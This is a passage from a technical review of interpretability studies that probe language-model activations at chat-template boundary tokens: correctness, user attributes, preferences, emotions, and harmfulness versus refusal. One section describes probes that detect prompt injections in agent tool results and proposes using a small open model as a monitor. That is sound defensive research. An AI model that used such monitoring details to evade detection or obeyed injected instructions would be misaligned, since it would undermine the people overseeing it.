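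Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifier had learned patterns specific to TriviaQA, while the probe had detected a transferable sign of the model's own competence. That is plausible, but the probe could also be responding to the fame of the person or place in the question. Fame predicts success for most models, and an encoder built for search may represent it poorly. Separating competence from fame would require questions that one model answers correctly and another does not.

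The probe did not transfer to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where it stayed near chance however much training data it had. The paper suggests that factual and arithmetic correctness lie along different directions. However, the same probe beat the best baseline by 0.28 to 0.39 on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic itself is probably not the obstacle. A GSM8K problem takes several steps, and the model can go wrong at any of them.

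Probes can predict success on multi-step problems if they are trained on such problems. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used a model's state before it began to write to predict whether its written reasoning would reach the right answer. On a set of olympiad problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for BERT, an older language model that received only the text. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the probe was right only 60.0 percent of the time, though it still did better than BERT. So the states contain some information about success on these problems that the trivia direction does not capture.

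Kazei found larger differences between models. His benchmark of 784 questions addresses a confound in earlier work, the training cutoff, after which a model has no training data. If a question set mixes famous older facts with recent events, a probe can predict errors by detecting a year such as 2025. Kazei added obscure facts from before the cutoff, which the model could have learned but often gets wrong. On questions from before the cutoff, the correctness probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat the best text baseline by only 3.0 percentage points, and on the obscure ones it did 2.5 points worse, with both differences within the noise.

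Kazei then tested other models and used two public datasets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The middle three columns below give the probe's advantage over the best text baseline, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of a correctness probe's advantage over always guessing the more common label remained when he tested the probe on a dataset it had not been trained on.

| Model | Refusal or wrong answer, Kazei's questions | Correct answer, PopQA | Correct answer, TriviaQA | Advantage kept on a new dataset |
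|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 | +4.4 | +9.6 | −14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 | not tested | not tested | −54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 | +24.9 | +21.3 | 81% |

A negative share means the transferred probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common label. Gemma's probe had the largest advantage of the three on ConfabQA's refusals, but Gemma's correctness probe transferred worst, so a good score on one dataset doesn't indicate whether a probe will generalize.

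Kazei suggests that training explains Llama's larger advantage. Llama 3's developers included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. But the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied this stage alone. Size alone does not explain the advantage, since Qwen3-4B has more parameters than the Llama model and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. The advantage also does not come mainly from predicting refusals. When Kazei dropped refusals from the data, it was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found transfer in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, so the weak results for Qwen may not extend to larger models.

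How well a text baseline predicts refusals depends on the questions. All of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were for events after its cutoff, so a year in the question might have been enough to predict them. When Kazei compared refusals only with wrong answers about the same period, the probe's advantage rose to 9.6 points. Llama refused 97.5 percent of the recent questions it failed to answer, so the probe could add little to what the date already predicted. On PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's refusal probe beat the text baselines by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

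### What the request calls for and what it contains

The probes described so far predict something about the model's reply. Others predict a property of the prompt itself. The text already contains the answer, so these probes test whether the model has extracted it in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum of the activations.

Choo and colleagues sort requests into eight classes by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing beyond a lookup, and whether they would change something, as a booking does. Setting an alarm for 17:15, for instance, changes something but needs no outside information or processing.

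Separate probes for each of the three properties were trained on 1,600 requests and tested on 920 others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers for the three properties were 14, 7 and 16 out of 32. Depending on the model, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of requests, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. A classifier using fragments of words reached 86.0 percent, so surface wording was enough to classify most requests correctly.

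The researchers wrote 220 more requests to test the probes on misleading wording. One asks how many cables are in a report titled "Current Stock" and gives the number in the question. The title suggests a live inventory, but the request needs no outside information. On this set, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58.2 and 62.3 percent, while no text baseline exceeded 38.6 percent. The probes evidently capture some of the meaning, but the drop of at least 30 points suggests that they also rely on the wording.

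Accuracy barely fell for one of the three properties, whether a request changes something. The Llama probe still reached 97 percent on the misleading requests that targeted this property. The label depends on the explicit verb, so a probe can get it right by recognising verbs. For example, "find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user means to book one.

Choo and colleagues also showed the models four examples and asked them to classify the requests in words. The models got all three properties right only 54.4 to 69.5 percent of the time, and the paper's title, *Structured but Silent*, refers to the gap between these answers and the probes' accuracy. Some of this gap may come from unfamiliar definitions, since the probes learned the researchers' definitions from 1,600 labelled examples. On Llama, the gap was about 1 point for whether the request changes something, but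 18 points for outside information, where the definition has to specify whether a fact the model may remember counts as available. The researchers also point out that they did not test whether the models use this information to choose a tool, which a probe alone can't show.

Dong and colleagues predict whether an agent's latest tool result contains an injected instruction, regardless of whether the agent then obeys it. They use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in environments such as email and Slack, and test eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They read the state at a boundary token next to the assistant role marker.

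Each test setting combines an environment, a type of attack and a set of instructions for the agent. The probes trained on eight settings, and the hardest test used 16 settings in which all three were new. The best layer in each model reached an AUC of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Even a probe trained on a single setting reached 0.944 on GLM-5.2, one of the largest models. On Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on English data scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of the benchmark, so it can't depend only on English trigger phrases.

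The probe needs a reasonable amount of training data to generalize to new settings. With small training sets on Qwen3-8B, its score rose quickly on the training data but lagged on new settings. The gap narrowed with more examples, and 256 were enough for an AUC of 0.909 on the hardest test. The probe may first learn shortcuts specific to its training data, which would explain the early gap.

Dong and colleagues' use of held-out environments and attacks is a strong test of transfer, but a random direction is a weak baseline. It can't show whether a separate text classifier would do as well, and another of their results suggests that one might. When they ran other models' conversations through Qwen3-8B, its probe detected the injections about as well as each model's own probe did. They suggest using a small open model this way to monitor models whose activations are not available. This makes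 sense for a property of the text, which any competent model can detect, but then the signal reveals little about the particular agent under attack.

The best layer was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, and later still in some other models. Two layers allow little processing of what a passage means for the model's task, so a probe that does best there probably responds to something fairly simple, such as text that looks like a command in the middle of a tool result.

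### What the user is like

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chat window that displayed the model's apparent estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They obtained the estimates with linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat, in which the user fit a given description.

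They trained probes at two positions. For the display, they appended the sentence "I think the {attribute} of this user is" as if the chatbot had begun to write it, and read the state at its last token. For steering, they read the state at the end of the user's last message. The percentages below are for the best layer on the validation data.

| Position | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
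|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the appended sentence | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| End of the user's last message | 96 | 91 | 93 | 95 |

Appending a sentence that prompts the model for the attribute adds only 2 or 3 points, so most of the information was already decodable at the end of the user's message.

Chen and colleagues note that accuracy rose with depth and take this as a sign that the probe doesn't simply pick up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because later layers can make many properties of a text easier to read with a weighted sum. Their quality check provides a better comparison. GPT-4 guessed the users' attributes from the conversations alone and matched the intended label for 88 percent of conversations on age, 93 percent on gender and 95 percent on socioeconomic status. GPT-4 had no training on these labels, so its figures can't be compared directly with the probe's, but the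 attributes could clearly be inferred from the text in most conversations.

The training conversations were deliberately generated to reflect the user's attributes. The request for a conversation with a male user, for example, included an instruction to make sure that the text reflected his gender. A probe trained on such data may detect stereotypes about a group that real users may not fit.

Later work studied those stereotypes directly. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) used only names and occupations as hints and found linear directions for demographic attributes in four open models. These directions followed stereotypical associations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that, for some groups, models kept to the stereotype even when the user had explicitly identified with a different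 group. Conversations with this kind of conflict are also a useful control for probes, because a probe that detects stereotyped topics would give a different answer from one that detects the user's stated identity.

A fixed list of attributes also misses whatever the researcher did not think to include. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Transluce, 2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about the user from its activations. They were concerned about cases such as a model inferring that a user is paranoid and then reinforcing unfounded fears. Their decoder outperformed asking the model directly and transferred to new contexts.

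### How strongly the model favours a task

Gilg and colleagues based their utility scores on which of two tasks a model chose to carry out. They drew the pairs from 6,000 tasks in five datasets, which included ordinary requests, maths problems and harmful requests. The larger the gap between two tasks' scores, the more reliably the model prefers the higher-scoring task.

The probe predicted a task's utility score from a prompt that contained only that task. It read the state at the end-of-turn token, a position that was chosen using separate data. The probe was trained on 4,000 tasks, with 1,000 used to set the regularisation strength and 1,000 for testing. On Gemma-3-27B, its predictions correlated with the utility scores at r of about 0.87, accounting for roughly three quarters of the variation between tasks. On Qwen-3.5-122B, r was about 0.94.

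A probe could do well just by recognising a task's topic. If Gemma tends to prefer maths problems to harmful requests, for example, the probe only has to tell the two apart. Gilg and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on each topic in turn after training it on the other 13. The correlation fell only to about 0.83 on Gemma and 0.87 on Qwen. The probe can't have memorised an average score for each topic, since it had no training examples from the topic it was tested on. But a broader property that isn't specific to one topic, such as how harmful or tedious a task is, could still account for much of the result. The researchers also pooled the predictions for all topics before computing the correlation, so it depends on how well the probe ranks topics against each other as well as how well it ranks tasks within a topic.

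To find out how much a description of the task could explain, they trained the same kind of probe on vectors from the text encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The probes on the models' own states did better in both cases, especially on unseen topics. The encoder is a hard baseline to beat because it may represent whether something is pleasant or harmful. But it is a different and smaller model, so some of the difference may come from how well each model represents the tasks.

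More convincing evidence comes from keeping the task the same and changing the model's preference. In one experiment, instructions such as "you adore cheese" were added, and the resulting changes in the model's choices and the probe's scores were compared. On tasks about the subject named in the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a maths problem about cheese. The task's difficulty and topic can't explain these changes, because both stayed the same. However, the instruction adds new text, and a probe might respond to the match between "adore cheese" and a task that mentions cheese.

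Comparing the probe with the text encoder helps answer this objection. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona and compared harmful tasks with harmless versions of them. They took the reading at the end of an answer they had written for the model, so this test concerns the reply, not the user's turn. The probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the harmless versions by default, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The encoder had the same information about the persona but still scored the harmful tasks lower, by 1.01 compared with 3.23 by default.

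More than one direction predicts preferences, and the one the probe finds depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. Refitting everything without Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, produced a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.705 to the original. Leaving out BailBench, a set of harmful requests, changed the direction much less (0.959).

### Prompts that differ only in a number

Changing one number in a prompt leaves fewer alternative explanations for a probe's result than adding an instruction. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous.

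The researchers built one vector per emotion from stories, instead of training a probe on such prompts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, for 171 emotion words and 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's states over the stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that vary a lot in emotionally neutral text. For the test prompts, they took the state at the colon after "Assistant", about two-thirds of the way through the model, and measured how far it pointed along each vector.

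The vectors come from stories, so they can't depend on quirks of the test prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues first tried them on twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. Each vector generally responded most to the message meant to suggest its emotion. The "loving" vector responded to all twelve, including a message about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. They connect this with the model's tendency to give sympathetic replies. If they are right, the state at that colon contains information about the tone of the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

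In the Tylenol prompts, the vectors' responses changed with the dose. Length and topic can't explain this, since only the number in the sentence changes. Difficulty is also unlikely to explain it, because the user reports the same kind of event each time. However, a single template can't rule out a vector that responds to large numbers in general. Testing for that requires another template in which a larger number is reassuring, such as the hours since the last dose. As that number rises, the activation of a vector that tracks danger should fall, while that of a vector that tracks the number's size should still rise. Sofroniew and colleagues used more than one template and conclude that the vectors track the prompt's meaning rather than its numerical patterns.

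## Which token at the turn boundary carries what

Most of the studies described above record one state per prompt, so they can show that a token's state contains some information, but not whether the previous token's state contains it too. Three studies read several neighbouring tokens of the same prompt, and their results seem to disagree. Zhao and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues found that, between the user's text and the end of the prompt, the states shift from reflecting mainly what the user wrote to reflecting mainly how the model will reply. Gilg and colleagues found almost no difference between one boundary token and the next.

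### Harmful requests and refused requests

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two kinds could be detecting either the harm or the coming refusal. To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues used the models' mistakes. They sorted instructions into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, counting a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". One harmless instruction that Llama 3 refused was "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which asks about an investment strategy.

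The two groups that the model handled correctly serve as reference points for the cosine score introduced earlier. If μ_RH is the average state of the refused harmful instructions at a given token and layer, and μ_AH that of the accepted harmless ones, the score of any other state h is

s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH)

If the states at a token group by harmfulness, harmful instructions that the model accepted should score above zero, like the harmful ones it refused, and harmless instructions that it refused should score below zero. If the states group by refusal, the signs should be reversed.

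| Instruction | Model's reply | Group it falls in at the last content token | Group it falls in at the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | refused harmful (reference) | refused harmful (reference) |
| Harmful | accepts | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless | refuses | accepted harmless | refused harmful |
| Harmless | accepts | accepted harmless (reference) | accepted harmless (reference) |

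In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, the average scores of the two groups of mistakes switched sides between the two tokens. At the last content token, the scores grouped by harmfulness in all layers. At the final prompt token, they grouped by refusal, starting in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

The researchers also scored the neighbouring tokens, from just before the last content token through the end of the prompt, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last content token was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models. The other positions did not necessarily group by refusal, because a position also fails this test if both kinds of mistake land on the same side. The scores therefore show that the harmfulness grouping is clearest at the last content token, but they don't show exactly where refusal takes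 over.

The type of harm also affects the state more at the last content token than at the final prompt token. At each of these tokens, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average state for harmless instructions from the average state for each category of harmful request. On Qwen2, the resulting direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity with the other categories' directions of 0.6 at the last content token and 0.89 at the final prompt token. The directions would be expected to be more alike at the final prompt token if the state there mostly reflects a refusal, since refusals are worded similarly whatever the reason. But the last content token is right next to the words that describe the harm, so its state may differ between categories partly because the wording differs.

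### How far the grouping can be trusted

Zhao and colleagues may not have compared the two tokens on the same instructions. An appendix suggests that they decided separately for each position which harmful instructions counted as accepted. They also had to use another dataset, Sorry-Bench, to find enough accepted instructions for the final prompt token. Some of the switch could therefore come from a change in the test set.

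A second comparison, on Llama 2, avoids this problem by scoring each instruction at both tokens and averaging over all layers. The harmless instructions the model refused still scored as harmless at the last content token. Many, but not all, of the harmful instructions it accepted scored as harmful there. The group averages in the first comparison hide such exceptions.

A harder problem is that instructions end in different tokens. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the last content token explained the readings of a harmfulness direction at that position. The same could have happened here. The refused harmless instructions come from XSTest, a set of innocent requests that contain alarming words, and the accepted harmless group includes the rest of XSTest. Both refused examples that Zhao and colleagues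 print end in a question mark. If most XSTest requests do, refused and accepted XSTest questions would have similar states at that token whether or not the model had recognised them as harmless.

Punctuation is less likely to explain the steering results, in which adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. But it could still explain the grouping, and a better test would end every instruction with the same token.

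The names of the two directions also depend on the grouping. The "harmfulness direction" and the "refusal direction" are both differences between refused harmful and accepted harmless instructions, mostly from the same datasets. They differ mainly in the token at which the researchers took the states. On Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.1, which is low but well above chance in 4,096 dimensions, so the directions do overlap. Taking the states at another token could also change a direction for reasons unrelated to refusal. The only justification for calling one direction harmfulness and the other refusal comes from the model's mistakes, where it accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones.

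*HARC* (2026) uses the same two positions and reports the same structure in five model families, so the result isn't limited to the three original models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions differed most in late layers, which suggests that the separation depends on layer depth as well as token position. But taking one direction from each token doesn't show whether harmfulness can still be decoded at the final prompt token.

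### A property can be present without dominating

Cosine similarity depends on the largest differences between states, so a smaller difference can have almost no effect on the score even if a probe could detect it easily.

Suppose that states have only two dimensions, the first for harmfulness and the second for refusal, and that both tokens contain both properties in different proportions. The table shows an example in which the model accepts a harmful instruction.

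| Token | Average of refused harmful | Average of accepted harmless | The accepted harmful instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last content token | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6 |
| Final prompt token | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6 |

The score changes sign, so the instruction moves from the refused harmful group to the accepted harmless one. But the first number is positive for harmful instructions and negative for harmless ones at both tokens, so a linear probe with weights (1, 0) would classify this instruction correctly at either position.

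In a real model, noise could make the smaller difference hard to detect, so the example shows only a possibility that the score doesn't rule out. Zhao and colleagues' finding is best understood as a claim about which property accounts for more of the difference between states at each token. They describe their work as an existence proof and allow that models may encode the two properties in other, interleaved ways.

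### The user's tone and the reply's tone

Sofroniew and colleagues faced a similar problem with emotion. A user with good news usually gets a cheerful reply, so a "happy" reading before the reply could reflect either speaker's emotion. They wrote eight prompts in which the speakers' emotions should differ. In one, the user says that AI systems make them nervous, and a good reply would be calm.

One study applied its emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. Readings at the two tokens were only weakly correlated (r = 0.11). The "loving" vector responded more strongly at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed.

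The model then continued each prompt for 20 tokens, and the researchers averaged the emotion readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with this average at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the full stop in the user's text, so the colon readings were better predictors of the reply's tone. But the experiment used only eight prompts, and 20 tokens is just a sentence or two.

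Using many vectors doesn't make up for having only eight prompts, because the readings for one prompt are not independent of each other. The correlation could also be high simply because the "loving" vector is always high and the "hostile" vector always low whenever the assistant speaks. If the calculation pools all emotions, readings at the colon would match those in the reply even if neither depended on the user's message. Subtracting each emotion's average across the eight prompts before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

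The three correlations probably don't come from the same set of readings either. If they did, the full stop and the colon together would account for the following share of the variation in the reply's readings:

R² = (0.87² + 0.59² − 2 × 0.11 × 0.87 × 0.59) / (1 − 0.11²) ≈ 1.00

A perfect prediction is implausible for measurements like these. The 0.11 may therefore come from a different selection of emotions than the other two figures, so combining it with them would be unwise.

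The captions describe the full stop as the user's final token, but in every prompt the question "What do you think?" comes after it. The last content token is therefore the question mark, whose state Sofroniew and colleagues leave out of this comparison. The question is the same in all eight prompts, so it adds nothing about the user's situation, but it does indicate that a reply is due and what kind. The change they found could begin anywhere between the full stop and the colon, including inside the user's own text.

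They got more detail by comparing readings along the whole message for pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one pair, a user says that things in a ten-year marriage have been really "good" or really "hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. Readings in early layers differed at the changed word but hardly at all in the text about the party. In late layers, the "happy" vector's readings continued to differ slightly through the shared text and differed strongly at the colon.

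In another pair, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. In late layers, the "terrified" vector responded more strongly to the larger dose. The difference began to grow within the user's message, even though the user sounds cheerful there, and peaked sharply where the reply begins. So the activations at the user's tokens reflect an assessment of the situation as well as the user's expressed feelings. The model may use that assessment at the end of the prompt to set the tone of the reply.

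The messages in each of these pairs end with the same tokens, so their endings can't explain the differences the way they might in the harmfulness study. But the pairs are illustrations and don't measure how often the boundary adds something that the last content token lacks.

### Preferences across the boundary

Gilg and colleagues chose where to apply their preference probe by comparing probes trained to predict the same utility scores. They trained probes at the end-of-turn token, the role marker and the final prompt token, and another on the average state over the task's own text.

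On Gemma-3-27B, the best correlations at the three boundary tokens were within 0.01 of each other, and the average over the task's text did visibly worse. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the role marker and the final prompt token did slightly better than the end-of-turn token, and the researchers did not test the average. In their other experiments, they used the end-of-turn token for Gemma and the final prompt token for Qwen, a choice they describe as a small optimisation.

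A finer sweep over 20 of Gemma's layers compared the role marker with the end-of-turn token. The probe at the role marker peaked at r = 0.835 in layer 29, and the probe at the end-of-turn token peaked at 0.825 in layer 32. Both correlations rose steeply through the first half of the network, stayed nearly level from layer 26 to layer 35, then declined slowly. At layer 2 the correlation was already about 0.6, probably because a rough idea of the task's topic is enough to predict some of the preference.

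Gilg and colleagues also write that the probes point in essentially the same direction whichever boundary token they come from. The similarity matrices in their appendix compare different layers at one token, so they support the claim for layers but not directly for tokens. Equal accuracy across tokens doesn't establish it either, because two probes with different directions can predict equally well.

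The end-of-turn result also helps explain why states predict later text. The state at the end-of-turn token predicts the task's utility as accurately as the state that produces the model's first word does. Because the template fixes the token after end-of-turn, the model doesn't need utility information to predict that token. Breadcrumbs therefore can't explain the result, which leaves pre-caching or circuit sharing.

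### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ most obviously in which tokens they compare. Gilg and colleagues did not test the last content token on its own. Zhao and colleagues found their clearest contrast between that token and the end of the prompt, and Sofroniew and colleagues took their earlier reading inside the user's text. If the main change happens as the model passes from the user's text to the template, three tokens that all come after it should look alike.

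The last word of the task could still score high even though the average over the task's text scored low, because the average includes early tokens, which cannot attend to the rest of the task.

The choice of label may also hide a difference between the boundary tokens. The utility score combines many influences on whether a model chooses a task, including whether the task is harmful and whether the model would refuse it. In most requests, these two go together. A probe could therefore rely more on harm at one boundary token and more on refusal at the next, and predict utility equally well at both. To see a difference, Gilg and colleagues would have to test harmful tasks that the model accepts and harmless tasks that it refuses, as in the groups of mistakes in the harmfulness study.

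A preference might also be a different kind of property from harmfulness or refusal. Harmfulness belongs to the request and refusal to the reply, so a model has some reason to represent harmfulness while it processes the message and refusal when it is about to answer. How much a model favours a task is relevant at both points, so there may be no later property to replace it.

Both published patterns could also come from the same model measured with different methods. A trained probe weights whatever predicts its label and can ignore much larger differences in the state, while cosine similarity to group averages reflects the largest differences. In the two-dimensional example above, a probe for harmfulness would do equally well at both tokens, even though the cosine score changes sign between them.

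The results are compatible, and the choice of tokens is probably the main reason they differ. It explains the flat result on Gemma without assuming anything about how models represent preferences. This would be easy to check with a preference probe at the last content token. If that probe also came within 0.01 of the others, the difference would have to lie in the property, the label or the method.

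For a probe with a well-defined label, it may matter little which boundary token a researcher measures. The choice between the last content token and a boundary token deserves more care, especially when the aim is to separate properties of the request from properties of the reply.

### What chat training changes

A base model has been pretrained but not chat-trained, so its training has done little to make it use the template's tokens. During chat training, every reply follows the same few tokens, so the model can learn to store information for the reply there. If this training creates the division between message and reply, activations at the template tokens should differ greatly between a base model and its chat version.

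Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, made this comparison for Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is a tool that describes the states of two models with one shared list of features. They run the same text through both models and approximate the states as

h_base ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,chat + b_chat

Here f_j is the strength of feature j at the current token, which is the same in both equations. The feature has a separate direction d_j in each model, and b is a constant vector. Training keeps only a small number of features active at a time. If a feature helps to describe the chat model's states but not the base model's, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The researchers measure this with

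Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A feature whose direction is equally long in both models scores 0.5, and one whose direction has zero length in the base model scores 1. Features that score above 0.9 are called "chat-only".

The usual way of training a crosscoder makes this number unreliable. It penalises the length of the directions, which can push a base direction to zero even when the base model represents the feature. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. With this rule, nearly all chat-only features passed separate checks that they were missing from the base model's states.

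Forty percent of these features were active mainly on template tokens, a large share given that these tokens make up a small part of most conversations. But template tokens include the markers around both the user's and the assistant's messages, so not all of this activity occurs at the boundary before a reply.

Many of the chat-only features concern how the model should reply. Some respond to requests the model is likely to refuse, others to a false claim by the user or to the length of answer the user asked for. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much more weakly to "When are people scared?". The refusal features have different triggers, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks about a group of people. This may be compatible with the study by Zhao and colleagues, which found similar refusal directions across categories. Directions averaged over many refused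 requests could share one large component and still contain smaller ones for each trigger. The two studies also used different models.

A feature can be active on template tokens without affecting the reply, so Minder and colleagues also measured the effect of the states themselves. They fed the base model's states from layer 13, halfway through the network, into the remaining layers of the chat model, except at template tokens, where they used the chat model's own states. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with those of the unaltered chat model using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

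| Part of the reply | KL divergence with chat states at template tokens only |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.239 |
| Second to tenth response tokens | 0.507 |

For comparison, they kept the base model's states everywhere and added the contributions of 1,588 features, the most chat-specific half of the 3,176 they examined. Over the early response tokens, this closed about half the gap between the base model's states and the chat model's. Using the chat model's states only at the template tokens closed as much of the gap or slightly more.

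The comparison leaves out the first response token because including it would have been unfair. The model predicts that token from the final prompt token, which is part of the template, so the altered run would have had the chat model's own state there and matched the chat model almost by construction. The effect on later response tokens is more interesting because the model predicts them at reply positions where it had only the base model's states. Information from the template tokens had to reach those positions through attention in the upper layers.

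This is good evidence that much of what chat training changes passes through the template tokens, but it doesn't show that the change starts there. By layer 13, the chat model's state at a boundary token includes what the lower layers collected from the user's message, so the swap also brings in the effects of training on how the model processes that message. The swap also left a considerable part of the gap unclosed.

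Minder and colleagues studied a small model at one layer, and their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond in different places. Chat-only features would therefore appear on template tokens whether chat training taught the model to recognise requests it should refuse, or took something the base model already computes and made it available just before the reply.

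Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models' safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in the fixed template that developers place between the user's instruction and the model's first word. Zhao and colleagues cite this in support of their view that the refusal signal forms there, and Minder and colleagues point out that it agrees with their crosscoder results. The three approaches are quite different, so their agreement is some evidence that the template tokens do more than pass on the user's text. The case for this is stronger for refusal than for most other properties.

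Training the same probe on a base model and on its chat version would make it hard to tell what chat training adds. If a probe for preferences works better on the chat model at the role marker, chat training may have given the model preferences that the base model lacks. Or it may only have taught the model to gather at that token a description of the task that the base model spreads over the task's own words. The base model is also at a disadvantage at the role marker because it was never trained to use that token. Reading the base model at the last word of the task avoids this problem, but then the comparison differs in both token position and model.

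Averaging over the whole message would reduce the effect of position, but it would include tokens that come before much of the task. A better control would be to take two chat models with different preferences and train probes on each model's states to predict both models' choices. If the states contain a model's own preferences and not just a description of the task, probes should be more accurate for the model whose states they use than for the other model.

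The four groups of instructions could serve the same purpose. Zhao and colleagues tested only chat models, but one could give the same instructions to the matching base models. The labels would still come from the chat models, because a base model rarely refuses in a recognisable way. If the base model's states grouped by harmfulness at the last content token but not by refusal at later tokens, chat training would probably be the source of the refusal grouping. If neither grouping appeared, chat training would have produced both.

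## What happens when the state at the boundary is changed

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can decode by patching a state, or adding or removing a direction, and checking whether the output changes. Few of these experiments change the activations at the boundary tokens. Several take a direction from a boundary token and apply it to the activations on the user's text, so they test its effect there rather than at the boundary.

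### Moving a last-token state between prompts

Researchers developed the method on models without chat training, which can infer a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", such a model continues with "small". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether the state at the last arrow contains the task in a form the model can use without the examples.

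Hendel and colleagues gave models examples of a task followed by a dummy query, such as "early →", and saved the state at the final arrow from a middle layer. They called this state a task vector. They then gave the model only a new word and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's state with the saved one. Because the saved state came from the dummy query, it couldn't already contain the answer for the new word. Across 18 simple tasks, models with the pasted state kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they reached with examples. With neither examples nor a pasted state, they reached only 10 to 20 percent.

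They also pasted task vectors into prompts that contained examples of a different task. In one test, the examples changed verbs to the past tense, but the vector came from prompts whose examples changed them to the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. In two other tests, its answers matched the vector's task 77 and 78 percent of the time, even though it could still attend to the conflicting examples.

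Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the last-token states of many prompts for the same task and added the average to the state in a prompt without examples. In GPT-J, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to only 9.5 percent. To find the attention heads that carry the task, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer infer the task, replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They then summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads into what they call a function vector. Adding this vector to the state instead raised accuracy to 57.5 percent.

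The average state also includes those heads' outputs, but everything else at that token is in it too and may have interfered. Todd and colleagues also added their vectors to the existing state about a third of the way through the model, while Hendel and colleagues replaced the state at whichever layer worked best. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 9.5 percent and the earlier result.

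In a later paper, *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a pasted state worked as well as real examples on a knowledge task but poorly on a categorization task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and acts like a single representative example. If so, task vectors should fail on tasks that one example can't convey. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the head-based method to relations between objects in images.

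*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the attention heads that most influence the answer with those that represent a concept most consistently across question formats. The top 20 of each had almost no heads in common. Where a model represents a concept most consistently is therefore a poor guide to which parts produce the answer.

### Copying the end-of-turn state

In all these prompts, the model produces the answer directly from the last token. In a chat prompt, a state pasted in at the end of the user's turn may have to affect the answer through the template tokens that follow. Gilg and colleagues tested this at the end-of-turn token in Gemma-3-27B.

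Suppose the model can either write a limerick or convert a table of temperatures, and it prefers the limerick. The experiment has four steps:

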